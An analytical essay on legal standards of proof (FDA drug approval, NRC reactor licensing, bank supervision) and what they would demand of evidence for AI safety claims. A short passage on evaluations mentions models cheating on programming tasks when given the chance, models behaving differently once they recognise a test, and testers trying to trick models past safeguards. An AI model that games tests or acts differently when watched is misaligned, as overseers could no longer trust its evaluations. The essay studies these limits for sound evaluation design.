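# Substantial evidence, reasonable assurance, and safety and soundness as standards of proof for AI

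## What a legal standard of proof specifies

A standard of proof specifies how convincing the evidence must be before a court or government agency may accept a factual claim and act on it. The best-known standard applies in criminal trials, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Regulators have their own standards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a new drug only if there is substantial evidence that it works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may license a reactor only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect the public. Bank supervisors such as the Federal Reserve may order a bank to stop a practice if they can show that it is unsafe or unsound.

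AI developers make safety claims about their products, for instance that a model could not help a novice build a biological weapon, but there is no settled standard for proving such claims. Older regulatory regimes are a natural place to look for one. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored American federal agencies on five traits that seemed relevant to an AI regulator, such as the expertise of their staff and how much their rules deal with risk assessment. The FDA, the NRC and three bank supervisors scored in the top 5 percent. None of the five traits concerns proof, so a high score does not show whether AI evidence could satisfy the agency's standard.

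### Three phrases that measure different things

"Substantial evidence", "reasonable assurance" and "unsafe or unsound" sound like three marks on one scale. They aren't.

The drug standard mainly prescribes a kind of evidence. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355* defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. A company with testimonials from ten thousand patients but no controlled study does not meet this standard.

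The reactor standard requires a degree of confidence in a level of safety, and these are two separate quantities. If a pump's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 starts, it would get through 3,000 starts without a failure only about 5 percent of the time. An engineer who sees 3,000 starts without a failure can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. A regulator could be strict about the confidence (95 percent) and lax about the level of safety (1 in 1,000), or the reverse.

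In banking, "safety and soundness" describes the kind of fault a supervisor must show. Other rules determine how strong the evidence of that fault must be.

It makes little sense to ask which of the three standards is strictest until they have been broken into comparable parts. Seven questions identify most of these parts, and they apply equally well to an AI developer's claims.

1. What claim must someone show? That a pill relieves one symptom is a much narrower claim than that a power plant will be safe for forty years.
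2. Who bears the burden of proof, meaning the duty to produce evidence and persuade the decision-maker?
3. How certain must the decision-maker be?
4. What evidence counts? Some standards admit anything relevant, while drug law insists on controlled studies.
5. Who judges the evidence? In the Third Circuit's *Warner-Lambert Company v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1986), a federal appeals case about enzyme pills for swelling, the manufacturers argued that their own experts' conclusions should bind the FDA. The court held that the decision belonged to the agency.
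6. When must the proof arrive? It may be due before anyone uses the product or only once a problem has appeared. Drug law does some of both, since the government must also withdraw an approval if new information shows that substantial evidence is lacking.
7. What happens if the evidence is missing? Under the drug statute the government must refuse a drug when it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe. A bank carries on as before if its supervisor cannot prove a fault.

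### Burden and degree

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. The article *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that if nobody introduces any evidence, the party with the burden loses. The burden also decides cases in which the evidence is evenly balanced. The Labor Department used to apply a "true doubt" rule to claims for black lung disease and dockworkers' injuries, under which the worker won such cases. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that rule in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). According to the law review article *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich* (1995), the Court did so because the rule conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work. Under that act, whoever asks for an order must prove the case for it, unless another statute provides otherwise.

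If tests of a new AI model are inconclusive, whether the developer can release it depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer cannot release the model if it must first prove the model safe, but it can if a regulator must prove the model dangerous in order to stop the release.

American courts recognise three main degrees of certainty. The U.S. Supreme Court set them out in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) and explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of a mistaken decision between the two sides. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the plaintiff must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the claim is more likely true than not, so the parties share the risk of error about equally. In a criminal case, society bears almost all the risk by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for matters such as accusations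 of fraud. Only preponderance translates readily into a number, anything above 50 percent, and courts have mostly declined to put figures on the other two.

Preponderance of the evidence is the default standard in civil cases. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay for grocery sales representatives, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the exceptions to three situations: a statute requires a higher standard, the Constitution requires one, or the government is taking unusually coercive action against an individual, such as revoking citizenship. The Court unanimously rejected the workers' argument that a strong public interest in the outcome is enough to raise the standard.

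The default is much the same in formal agency hearings. The Securities and Exchange Commission had barred a mutual fund manager for life from working with investment advisers, and he argued in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that so severe a penalty required clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had chosen preponderance in the Administrative Procedure Act. The NRC's *Degree of Proof Necessary in a Regulatory Enforcement Action*, which rests on a memorandum from the same year, adopts preponderance for the NRC's enforcement hearings, where the agency bears the burden of proof. Those hearings concern fines and suspended licences, and their standard of proof does not define the reasonable assurance that a new reactor needs.

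The labels may have little effect on what people decide. The Court in *Addington* admitted that no directly relevant studies showed how jurors understood the three levels, and that the true effect might be unknowable. It still thought the choice of level mattered, partly as a signal to the decision-maker of how serious the decision was.

*Addington* also comes closer than the other cases to the problem that AI poses, because the science in it was weak. A mother had petitioned to have her son committed indefinitely to a Texas mental hospital, and he argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that psychiatric diagnosis was so fallible that a state might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous, and people who needed treatment would go without. The Court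 instead required clear and convincing evidence, fitting the standard to what the experts could supply.

An AI developer could make a similar plea: the science of testing models is young, so until it matures the law should not demand a certainty that nobody can provide. The plea has some force, but the Court in *Addington* relied partly on the chance to correct mistakes later, since doctors and family would go on watching the patient. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, cannot take them back. The makers of the enzyme pills also tried a version of this argument and lost. They said their pills were meant for use alongside other treatments, and that it would be unconscionable to deny painkillers to patients recovering from surgery just to isolate the pills' effect in a trial. The Third Circuit accepted that such trials were harder to run, but it upheld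 the FDA's demand for strict controls because expert witnesses had described ways to control for the other medicines. The two cases seem to differ in whether better evidence could be obtained.

### The same words with other meanings

"Substantial evidence" has a second meaning in American law, and confusing the two causes problems. When someone challenges an agency's decision in court, the judges usually ask whether the agency's record contains substantial evidence for its findings, rather than weighing the facts afresh. In this setting, the standard requires little evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) describes it as "more than a mere scintilla", or enough that a reasonable mind might accept the conclusion.

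*Biestek* shows how low that standard is. A former construction worker had applied for disability benefits. An expert testified that he could work as a bench assembler or sorter, and that the economy had 240,000 jobs of the first kind and 120,000 of the second. She said her figures came partly from her own private surveys, but declined to hand them over. The U.S. Supreme Court held that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony, and that judges should consider each case as a whole. A court can therefore uphold an agency's finding based on evidence that outsiders have never been able to check, which matters when a company keeps its test data private.

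The enzyme case involved both meanings of substantial evidence. The manufacturers had submitted 31 studies, but the FDA rejected every one as inadequate or poorly controlled, so they failed the demanding drug-law test. The Third Circuit then reviewed the FDA's rejections under the courts' easier test, found a reasonable basis for each, and upheld the decision.

Substantial evidence is a lenient test that judges use to review an agency's findings. An agency finding the facts for itself needs at least a preponderance of the evidence. The Federal Trade Commission confused the two standards when it suspended a lawyer, Francis Charlton, for passing a confidential document about an investigation of cereal companies to his employer, General Foods, which was one of those companies. Charlton said he had not known what was in the document. The commission decided against him on what it called substantial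 evidence, which it took to be "something less than the weight of the evidence". The D.C. Circuit ordered the suspension vacated in *Francis J. Charlton v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976).

Congress let drug makers prove effectiveness by substantial evidence rather than by a preponderance of the evidence, and the Third Circuit described preponderance as the higher standard. The drug test is therefore strict about the kind of study required but, at least on paper, fairly lenient about how far the supporting evidence must outweigh the contrary evidence.

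"Reasonable assurance" also has a separate meaning in auditing, where it is the high but not absolute confidence auditors must reach that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance about an AI company's records is making a claim about those records, not the finding that the NRC makes about a reactor.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any standard for approving a product trades off the risk of approving something dangerous against the risk of blocking something safe. A tougher standard lowers the first risk but raises the second, and only better evidence reduces both.

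How tough the standard should be depends on what each error costs. Suppose that approving a dangerous product does 9 units of harm, that blocking a safe one forgoes 1 unit of benefit, and that correct decisions cost nothing. A regulator who is 80 percent sure that the product is safe faces an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from approving it and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from blocking it, so blocking is better. At 95 percent the figures are 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and approval wins. The break-even point is 90 percent. In general, if D is the harm from approving a dangerous product and B the benefit lost by blocking a safe one, the regulator should approve only when the probability of safety exceeds

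D / (D + B).

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. This is the preponderance standard, and it fits the Court's remark that ordinary litigants share the risk of error equally. If the harm is 999 times the benefit, the threshold rises to 99.9 percent.

The calculation leaves out other options regulators usually have, such as asking for more tests, approving a product for limited uses, or approving it and continuing to monitor it. It also leaves out whether an error can be undone, which affects how much harm it does. For AI, the bigger difficulty is estimating the probability that a product is safe. A threshold of 99.9 percent is not much help to a regulator who cannot tell from the evidence whether that probability is 99.9 percent or 90 percent.

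### What AI evaluations measure

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, so it has no single "condition of use" like the one stated on a drug label. Most of the evidence about such models comes from evaluations, and the main kinds of evaluation support different claims.

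A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a security flaw in software. Success is good evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because better instructions, extra tools or more time might have let the model succeed. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's abilities elicitation, and the strength of a claim that a model cannot do something depends on how good the elicitation was.

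Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might give it a programming task that it can pass by cheating and count how often it cheats. The count applies only to the situations they tried, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each.

A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model work. Testers try to trick the model into answering dangerous requests or to get past the filters that screen its answers. If they fail, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how skilled they were and how long they tried.

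A good score on any of these does not by itself establish a claim about harm in the world. In one of the 31 enzyme studies, on swelling after hand surgery, the drug and placebo groups differed by a statistically significant amount, but the largest gap was about a quarter of an inch. The FDA rejected the study, partly on expert testimony that a difference of that size was "therapeutically trivial". Similarly, a model's score on a set of virology questions does not show how much further a novice in a laboratory would get with the model's help.

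## Drug approval: substantial evidence from controlled trials

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States without proving that it worked. A 1938 law required the company to file an application about the drug's safety, and the application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected. *Public Law 87-781* (1962) required companies to prove effectiveness as well, and required the FDA to approve each application before the drug could be sold.

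Congress defined substantial evidence in 1962 as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, and the definition is still in the U.S. Code at 21 U.S.C. 355(d). The investigations must include clinical ones, meaning studies in patients, and the investigators must be experts "qualified by scientific training and experience". The company must show that such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works, not that all of them would. That conclusion covers only the conditions of use on the drug's label, so good trials of a pill for arthritis pain in adults do not prove that it treats migraine.

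### What makes a study well controlled

The statute does not define "adequate and well-controlled", but the FDA did in a regulation, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (21 CFR 314.126). The regulation is based on the premise that patients who take a drug may get better for reasons unrelated to the drug. The illness may have run its course, the patients may feel better because they expected to, or a hopeful doctor may record an improvement that a neutral one would not see. A study has to separate the drug's effect from these other influences.

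A trial needs a control to show what would have happened without the drug. The regulation recognises five kinds. Patients in the control group may receive a placebo, a different dose of the same drug, no treatment, or another drug known to work. The fifth kind is a historical control, which compares the trial's patients with records of earlier patients. The FDA usually keeps historical controls for special cases, such as cancers with high and predictable mortality, or general anaesthetics, whose effect is obvious.

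If patients in a study do equally well on a new drug and an old one, it may be that both drugs worked or that neither did. Under the regulation, the company should therefore assess whether its study could have detected a difference between the drugs, and explain why they should be considered effective in that study.

The method of assigning patients to groups must limit bias. If doctors gave the new drug to their healthier patients, the drug would look effective even if it did nothing. Most trials assign patients at random, which tends to balance the groups on age, severity of disease and other traits, including unmeasured ones. Investigators must also guard against bias from patients, observers and data analysts, usually by blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment.

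Outcomes must be "well-defined and reliable", and the trial's protocol, the plan that the company writes in advance, should describe how it will analyse them. Without such a plan, a company could measure many outcomes and then pick one on which the drug appeared to work. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If the company measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that the drug appears to work on at least one of them is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent.

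The drug itself must be standardised in identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form, so that it is clear which product the results apply to. Uncontrolled studies may support a controlled one but cannot be the sole basis for approval, and the FDA will not consider isolated case reports. The regulation lets the FDA waive any of the design criteria for a particular study if they do not reasonably apply to it, but anyone who petitions for a waiver must describe what the investigators did instead and explain why the result is still substantial evidence.

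### Why doctors' experience was not enough

The U.S. Supreme Court considered these rules in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). Hynson made Lutrexin, a drug it recommended for premature labour, threatened or repeated miscarriage, and painful periods. The FDA had told the company that its studies were not well enough controlled to justify these claims, but it let the application take effect in 1953 because the law then required companies to show only that a drug was safe.

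After 1962 the FDA had to re-examine every drug of this kind, and about 4,000 were still on the market. It hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to set up expert panels, and asked manufacturers to send the panels their best data. Hynson sent a list of published articles, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter, which did not persuade the panel. Hynson later submitted more material, but the FDA found this inadequate too and withdrew the drug's approval without a hearing.

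The Court agreed with the FDA about what kind of evidence counts. It concluded from the congressional hearings before the 1962 law that the "impressions or beliefs of physicians, no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". It put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The law exempts a drug from the approval process if experts generally recognise it as safe and effective, and Hynson wanted to prove such recognition with doctors' testimony and the existing literature. The Court held that general recognition requires at least substantial evidence, so a consensus among experts could not replace controlled studies.

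The Court accepted that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a company whose evidence plainly did not meet the regulation, but a majority thought Hynson's submission was good enough to warrant one. The Court noted that some of the rules call for judgement, and that a reader cannot always tell just from reading a study whether its patients were "suitable" or its methods "adequate".

The review's results are the best support for the Court's distrust of clinical impressions. The panels examined about 16,500 claims that manufacturers had made for the 4,000 drugs and found that 70 percent lacked substantial evidence. They found only 434 drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. Some of the unsupported claims may still have been true, but doctors had been prescribing drugs for years on claims that nobody had properly tested.

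### From two trials to one

The 1962 definition refers to "investigations" in the plural, and the FDA generally took this to mean at least two trials. In 1997 Congress amended the law to let the agency accept "one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation and confirmatory evidence" if it decides the two together are sufficient. Confirmatory evidence comes from outside the main trial and supports its result, for example by showing how the drug acts in the body or that it works in a related disease.

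The second trial gradually became less common. Pivotal trials are the main trials that companies rely on for approval. According to earlier work cited in Kaplan (2026), *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, two pivotal trials supported about 81 percent of approvals in the mid-1990s but only about 53 percent by 2015 to 2017. Kaplan catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. From 2017 onward, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. These counts don't show whether the remaining trials were better or worse than the old ones.

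Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in February 2026 that one trial would be the default for approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept the statistical case for two trials. If companies tested inert substances, a second trial would cut false positives from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000, because a useless drug would have to pass by chance twice. But they argue that companies rarely test inert substances any more. Researchers now learn a good deal about how a drug acts from laboratory work before any large trial begins, and a pivotal trial costs between $30 million and $150 million. They add that a second trial doesn't protect against error if it has the same weak control group or poorly chosen outcome as the first. They would still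 require more than one trial when a drug's mechanism is vague, when the outcome is short-term or indirect, or when the first trial has some defect.

Much of the early criticism concerned how the two officials had made the policy. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, interviewed Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, who asked what data the decision was based on and whether anyone else at the agency had taken part in it. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the factors in the article reasonable and said that over half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supportive evidence, but he thought a short journal piece could not include all the detail the policy needed. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the FDA's cancer centre, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the change and the way it was announced had contributed to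 his leaving the agency.

Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen asked whether the new default was official policy or merely two officials' opinion. In *Outrage of the Month*, Steinbrook (2026) also doubted that the FDA was applying any standard consistently. In March 2026 it approved leucovorin, an existing drug, for a rare disorder that limits the supply of folate to the brain. According to Steinbrook, the agency relied on published case reports and its own literature review, with no clinical trial. That is hard to reconcile with a regulation that rules out isolated case reports.

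A more technical objection is that the argument from biology works better for some diseases than for others. *From Signal to Certainty* (2026) uses the example of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Treatments for it often have modest effects, patients' symptoms fluctuate, and few laboratory measures reliably predict whether a patient will benefit. In such a disease, a single trial can easily give the wrong answer, and there is little other evidence to correct it. Prasad and Makary's exceptions would probably cover some of these drugs, but a company would have to guess in advance whether its drug was one of them.

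### The June 2026 draft guidance

The FDA made the policy more official in June 2026 with a revised draft of its guidance to industry. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes two ways to win approval with a single trial, and each makes up for the missing trial differently.

One way is to pair an ordinary well-controlled trial with strong confirmatory evidence. The FDA generally expects this evidence to come from other controlled trials, either of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar approved drugs. For example, if the FDA has approved a cancer drug for patients whose tumours resisted earlier treatment, the trials behind that approval could support a single new trial of the drug as a first treatment for the same cancer.

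The other way is to run a highly persuasive trial, which may need no confirmation beyond the early-phase research that justified starting it. The trial should enrol a broad population at several sites and measure something that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible harm. It should have little missing data, and its results should largely agree across outcomes and patient groups.

Both ways are stricter than the February article might suggest. Prasad and Makary listed mechanistic science and animal models among the possible kinds of confirmatory evidence. The draft discusses evidence of mechanism mainly as a concession for serious or rare diseases with few treatments. Even for these diseases, scientists should understand the disease well and the drug should act directly on its main cause, such as by correcting a defect in a single gene.

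The draft also discusses the usual statistical threshold, a one-sided significance level of 0.025. If a drug had no effect, a trial using this threshold would have at most a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly showing success. The threshold is a convention rather than part of the statute. The FDA may want a stricter one when there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work, and it may accept a looser one for a severe disease with no good treatment. The drug's effect must also be large enough to matter to patients, and the FDA cites the court decision about enzyme pills for this requirement.

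When a company runs two trials, the FDA prefers them to have different designs, because an unnoticed flaw is more likely to distort both trials if they are identical. The agency also considers every relevant trial, including those that failed, and a trial that rules out a meaningful benefit can cast doubt on the successful ones.

In *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins interprets the draft as making one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default. The previous draft (2019) began with two trials and treated a single large trial as a possible equivalent. The FDA removed the discussion of equivalence because it might have caused confusion. Under the statute, a company with one trial must supply confirmatory evidence, however good the trial is.

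As of early December 2026, the FDA had not finalised the guidance and labelled it "Not for implementation". The agency took comments for 90 days and plans to withdraw its 1998 guidance once the new one is final. Even then, the new guidance will not bind the agency or anyone else. The statute, which did not change in 2026, still sets the legal standard.

### What a positive trial is worth

The draft notes that the risk of approving a useless drug depends on the chance, before the trial, that the drug works, the trial's false-positive rate, and the trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a drug that works.

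Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 10 percent work, in trials with 80 percent power and a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent. Of the 100 drugs that work, 80 succeed in their trials. Of the 900 that don't, 22.5 succeed by chance. Only 80 of the 102.5 successes are genuine, so a single positive trial gives about 78 percent confidence that the drug works, even though the false-positive rate is only 2.5 percent.

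Now suppose that every drug must pass two independent trials. Of the drugs that work, 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 pass both. Of the others, 900 × 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.56 do. Confidence rises to 64 / 64.56, or about 99 percent. In general, if p is the prior chance that a drug works, w the power and a the false-positive rate, the confidence after one positive trial is

pw / (pw + (1 − p)a),

and for two independent trials w and a become w² and a². The prior chance makes a large difference:

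| Chance that the drug works before the trials | After one positive trial | After two positive trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 24 percent | 91 percent |
| 10 percent | 78 percent | 99 percent |
| 50 percent | 97 percent | 99.9 percent |

In effect, Prasad and Makary argue that most modern drugs belong near the bottom of the table, where a second trial adds little. Their critics worry about the drugs nearer the top. Besides costing more money, requiring two trials blocks 36 of the 100 drugs that work in this example, while requiring one blocks 20.

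To replace the second trial, confirmatory evidence would have to be as strong as a positive trial result, which is 32 times as likely if the drug works as if it is useless (0.8 / 0.025). Suppose the evidence, perhaps a change in a blood test, is only three times as likely if the drug works. Added to one positive trial, it moves the odds from 80 to 22.5 up to 240 to 22.5, or about 91 percent confidence. That is a real improvement but well short of the 99 percent that two positive trials would give. The evidence also has to be new. If promising laboratory results were the reason for putting the prior chance at 10 percent, nobody should count them again as confirmation. The risk of double counting is a weakness in letting early research confirm a later trial, and it may be why the FDA insists that such a trial be highly persuasive.

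A single trial can in theory match two if it meets a stricter threshold. With a false-positive rate of 0.000625 and the same power, one successful trial gives about 99 percent confidence, but it needs roughly twice as many patients. Califf said that many of the large heart trials he had worked on essentially met this two-trial criterion.

These figures assume that chance is the only source of error. Suppose that in 2 percent of the programmes for useless drugs, a shared flaw makes both trials come out positive. For example, patients might recognise from a side effect that they are on the real drug, and so walk farther in the six-minute test used to measure the outcome. That adds 18 false successes to the 0.56, and confidence after two positive trials falls from 99 percent to about 78 percent. A second test adds little evidence if it repeats the first one's mistake, and the same is true when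 AI developers run several evaluations with the same weak elicitation.

### Safety has a different standard

"Substantial evidence" applies only to whether a drug works. On safety, the U.S. Code requires the government to refuse approval if the company's investigations do not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe. The government must also refuse if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, or fail to show that it is safe, under the conditions on the label. So the company also has the burden of proof on safety, but the statute does not limit the company to controlled studies. According to the regulation on trial design, uncontrolled studies can provide valuable safety data.

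In *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, a federal appeals court described both tests as "broad judgmental concepts". The safety test is arguably broader, since what counts as a reasonably applicable method changes as science does. Congress planned for this by requiring the government to withdraw an approval if tests by new methods, considered together with the old evidence, reveal that a drug is not shown to be safe. Testing methods for AI change every few months, so under a similar rule, having passed last year's tests would do little to protect a system's approval.

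All drugs have adverse effects, as the FDA points out, so the agency judges a drug's safety by whether its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. A riskier drug may need a larger benefit and firmer proof of it. The same rate of liver damage might be acceptable in a drug for a fatal cancer and unacceptable in one for hay fever. Judging a drug's safety therefore requires knowing what it is for and how well it works.

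### What it means to see no harm

Suppose n people take a drug and none suffers a particular serious harm. The drug may still cause that harm, so how common could it be?

If each person independently has a chance r of being harmed, the chance that all n escape is (1 − r)ⁿ. A large r would make this a remarkable piece of luck. To find the largest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set the chance of such luck at 5 percent:

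(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, and so

r ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians often call this the rule of three. The pump in the previous section, which had 3,000 starts and no failures, is an example.

Companies often give a drug for a common condition to a few thousand people before approval. If 3,000 people took it and none had liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If 2 million people then take the drug, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 2,000 cases. A harm that affects 1 person in 10,000 has only about a 26 percent chance of appearing even once among 3,000 people. Ruling out a rate that high at 95 percent confidence would take 30,000 people without a case.

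In practice, the position is usually somewhat worse than the formula suggests. A six-month trial cannot detect a harm that takes five years to develop. Trials may exclude the frailest patients, who may be the most vulnerable. The formula is also useful only for harms that are easy to recognize when they happen. If a drug slightly raises the rate of heart attacks, both groups will have heart attacks, and detecting the difference can take far more patients.

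For these reasons the FDA keeps monitoring a drug after approving it. It can require further studies, and the government can suspend an approval immediately if it finds an imminent hazard to public health. Prasad and Makary said the agency was introducing the one-trial default alongside a new effort to collect data on products already in use, though Califf complained that they gave no details.

The rule of three also shows that dropping the second trial makes harms harder to detect, which people tend to miss when they argue about effectiveness. Knowing a drug's mechanism may help to show that it works, but it is a poor substitute for the thousands of extra patients in whom an unexpected harm might have appeared. The FDA acknowledges in its draft that a trial big enough to prove effectiveness may be too small or too short to show safety, and that the company may then need a larger trial or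 another one.

An AI developer can collect far more cases than a drug company, because running a model a million times is comparatively cheap. If the model fails in none of a million tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in a million, provided the tests are independent and resemble real use. A million variations on fifty questions may contain little more information than the fifty questions. People trying to misuse a model also search for inputs that make it fail, so its failure rate on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how often it will fail for them.

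### What the standard would ask of an AI evaluation

Taken literally, the drug standard would rule out much of the evidence that now supports claims about AI. An expert who spends a week with a model and comes away reassured is in the same position as the doctors who believed in Lutrexin. The expert may be right, but has no comparison to separate the model's effect from everything else. An evaluation would need at least four features to count as an adequate and well-controlled study.

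Applying this standard to AI would require a fixed product. Drug law requires a standardised drug, and the nearest equivalent for AI is a specific version of a model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards. Developers change all of these often. The FDA lets a company change a drug's dose or form without repeating its effectiveness trials if other evidence, such as similar levels of the drug in the blood, links the new version to the old. An AI developer would need a comparable measurement and would have to show that it predicts how the updated model behaves.

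It would also need a stated use. A drug label names a condition, a dose and a group of patients, and the evidence has to match all three. Makers of AI medical devices can already state such a use, and they face their own evidence standard. The maker of a general-purpose model would have to break a broad claim of safety into narrower ones, such as the claim that the model does not help people without scientific training grow a dangerous virus.

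That claim is about the difference a model makes, so testing it requires a comparison group, which a score on a set of test questions lacks. The obvious design is to randomly assign similar people to attempt the same task either with the model or with the internet but no model. Researchers have run similar trials of AI assistance.

Finally, the developer would have to choose the main outcome and the method of analysis before seeing any results. This is especially important because a developer making a safety claim usually hopes to find no effect, whereas most drug trials are meant to find one. A small or careless trial will often find no effect even when there is one, so the developer has less reason to do the work well. The drug regulation addresses a similar problem when a company says that its drug is as good as an older one, and calls for an assessment of whether the study could have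 detected a difference. A developer would likewise have to say in advance how much extra help to a novice would be too much, and recruit enough people to detect it.

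## Reactor licensing: what reasonable assurance means in court

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the NRC must find that a reactor will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before it licenses the plant to operate. It must also refuse any licence that would be "inimical" to public health and safety. The Act does not define either term or specify how certain the agency must be, and it does not require controlled trials or any other particular kind of evidence.

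The NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), have read the Act to require reasonable assurance that a plant can run without endangering the public. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that reading in 1961, and most of what courts have since said about proof in reactor licensing concerns the phrase "reasonable assurance".

### Building before the proof is complete

In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. The design was fairly new, and the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) expert advisory committee was noncommittal at best about its safety. The AEC issued a provisional construction permit anyway. Three labour unions objected that the AEC had to establish the reactor's safety before anyone built it.

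The AEC found reasonable assurance, "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", that a reactor of this general type could operate at the site without undue risk. It did not claim to have proved the reactor safe, and said it would want a higher degree of assurance before letting the company switch it on.

The Supreme Court upheld the construction permit in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) regulations allowed it to approve construction with technical information missing if it was satisfied that the company would supply the information later. The AEC could therefore postpone its definitive safety finding until it considered the operating licence. The Court thought this sensible because the technology was changing quickly and engineers might solve a problem while building the plant. Reasonable assurance can thus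 require more certainty for an operating licence than for a construction permit.

The unions feared that the AEC would never turn down a finished plant. The Court replied that the company was building at its own risk and that the AEC had no authority to consider the money already spent. Even with a licence, the reactor would reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each. Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He wrote that once a company has invested millions "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant.

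AI developers are in a similar position, because they pay to train a model before anyone can test what it can do. A regulator that waited until the model was finished to examine it would face the pressure that Douglas described.

### The fault at North Anna

The fullest judicial account of the evidence behind reasonable assurance comes from a case about the North Anna power station in Virginia. The Virginia Electric and Power Company had begun building two reactors there and had applied to build two more when excavation exposed a geological fault. The AEC ordered an investigation, and its licensing board held a twelve-day hearing that produced 2,593 pages of testimony.

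Under the regulations, the board had to decide whether the fault was "capable", a factual question about the past rather than a vague one about future safety. A fault was capable if it met at least one of three conditions: it had moved at or near the surface in the past 35,000 years, or repeatedly in the past 500,000; instruments had linked it directly to noticeable earthquakes; or it was connected to another capable fault, so that movement on one could be expected to come with movement on the other.

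Geologists dated the fault's last movement in three ways. The most important evidence was saprolite, a soft, clay-rich material that forms when rock weathers in place. It lay 80 to 100 feet deep at the site, and the fault ran through it, so any movement since it formed would have damaged it. The investigators measured its fractures and examined it under microscopes, but found no damage. They then estimated how long that much saprolite would take to form. The most cautious method gave more than 500,000 years, and others gave between 600,000 and 2 million.

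In a second study, an expert compared the soil above the saprolite with soils described in the scientific literature and concluded that it was at least a million years old and that the fault had not moved in that time. A government geologist agreed that the soil was undisturbed but would say only that it was of "considerable antiquity". The board considered this the least reliable of the three methods.

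The third study dated adularia, a mineral found in cracks in the bedrock. The cracks cut across and offset the fault, so the fault had to be older. Potassium-argon dating, which uses the radioactive decay of potassium into argon, showed that the adularia was at least 250 million years old. The board thought it very unlikely that the fault had moved in the past 200 million years.

In *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding that the fault was not capable. All the evidence was observational, because nobody could make the fault move or compare the site with a control. Much of its strength came from agreement among three methods that could go wrong in different ways. Suppose each method had a 10 percent chance of making a recently active fault look old. If their errors were independent, all three would mislead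 the board in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent, of such cases. The saprolite and soil studies probably shared some assumptions about how slowly rock weathers, though a mistake about weathering would not affect the potassium-argon date. A sceptic might therefore count the first two as one method and put the figure at 1 percent.

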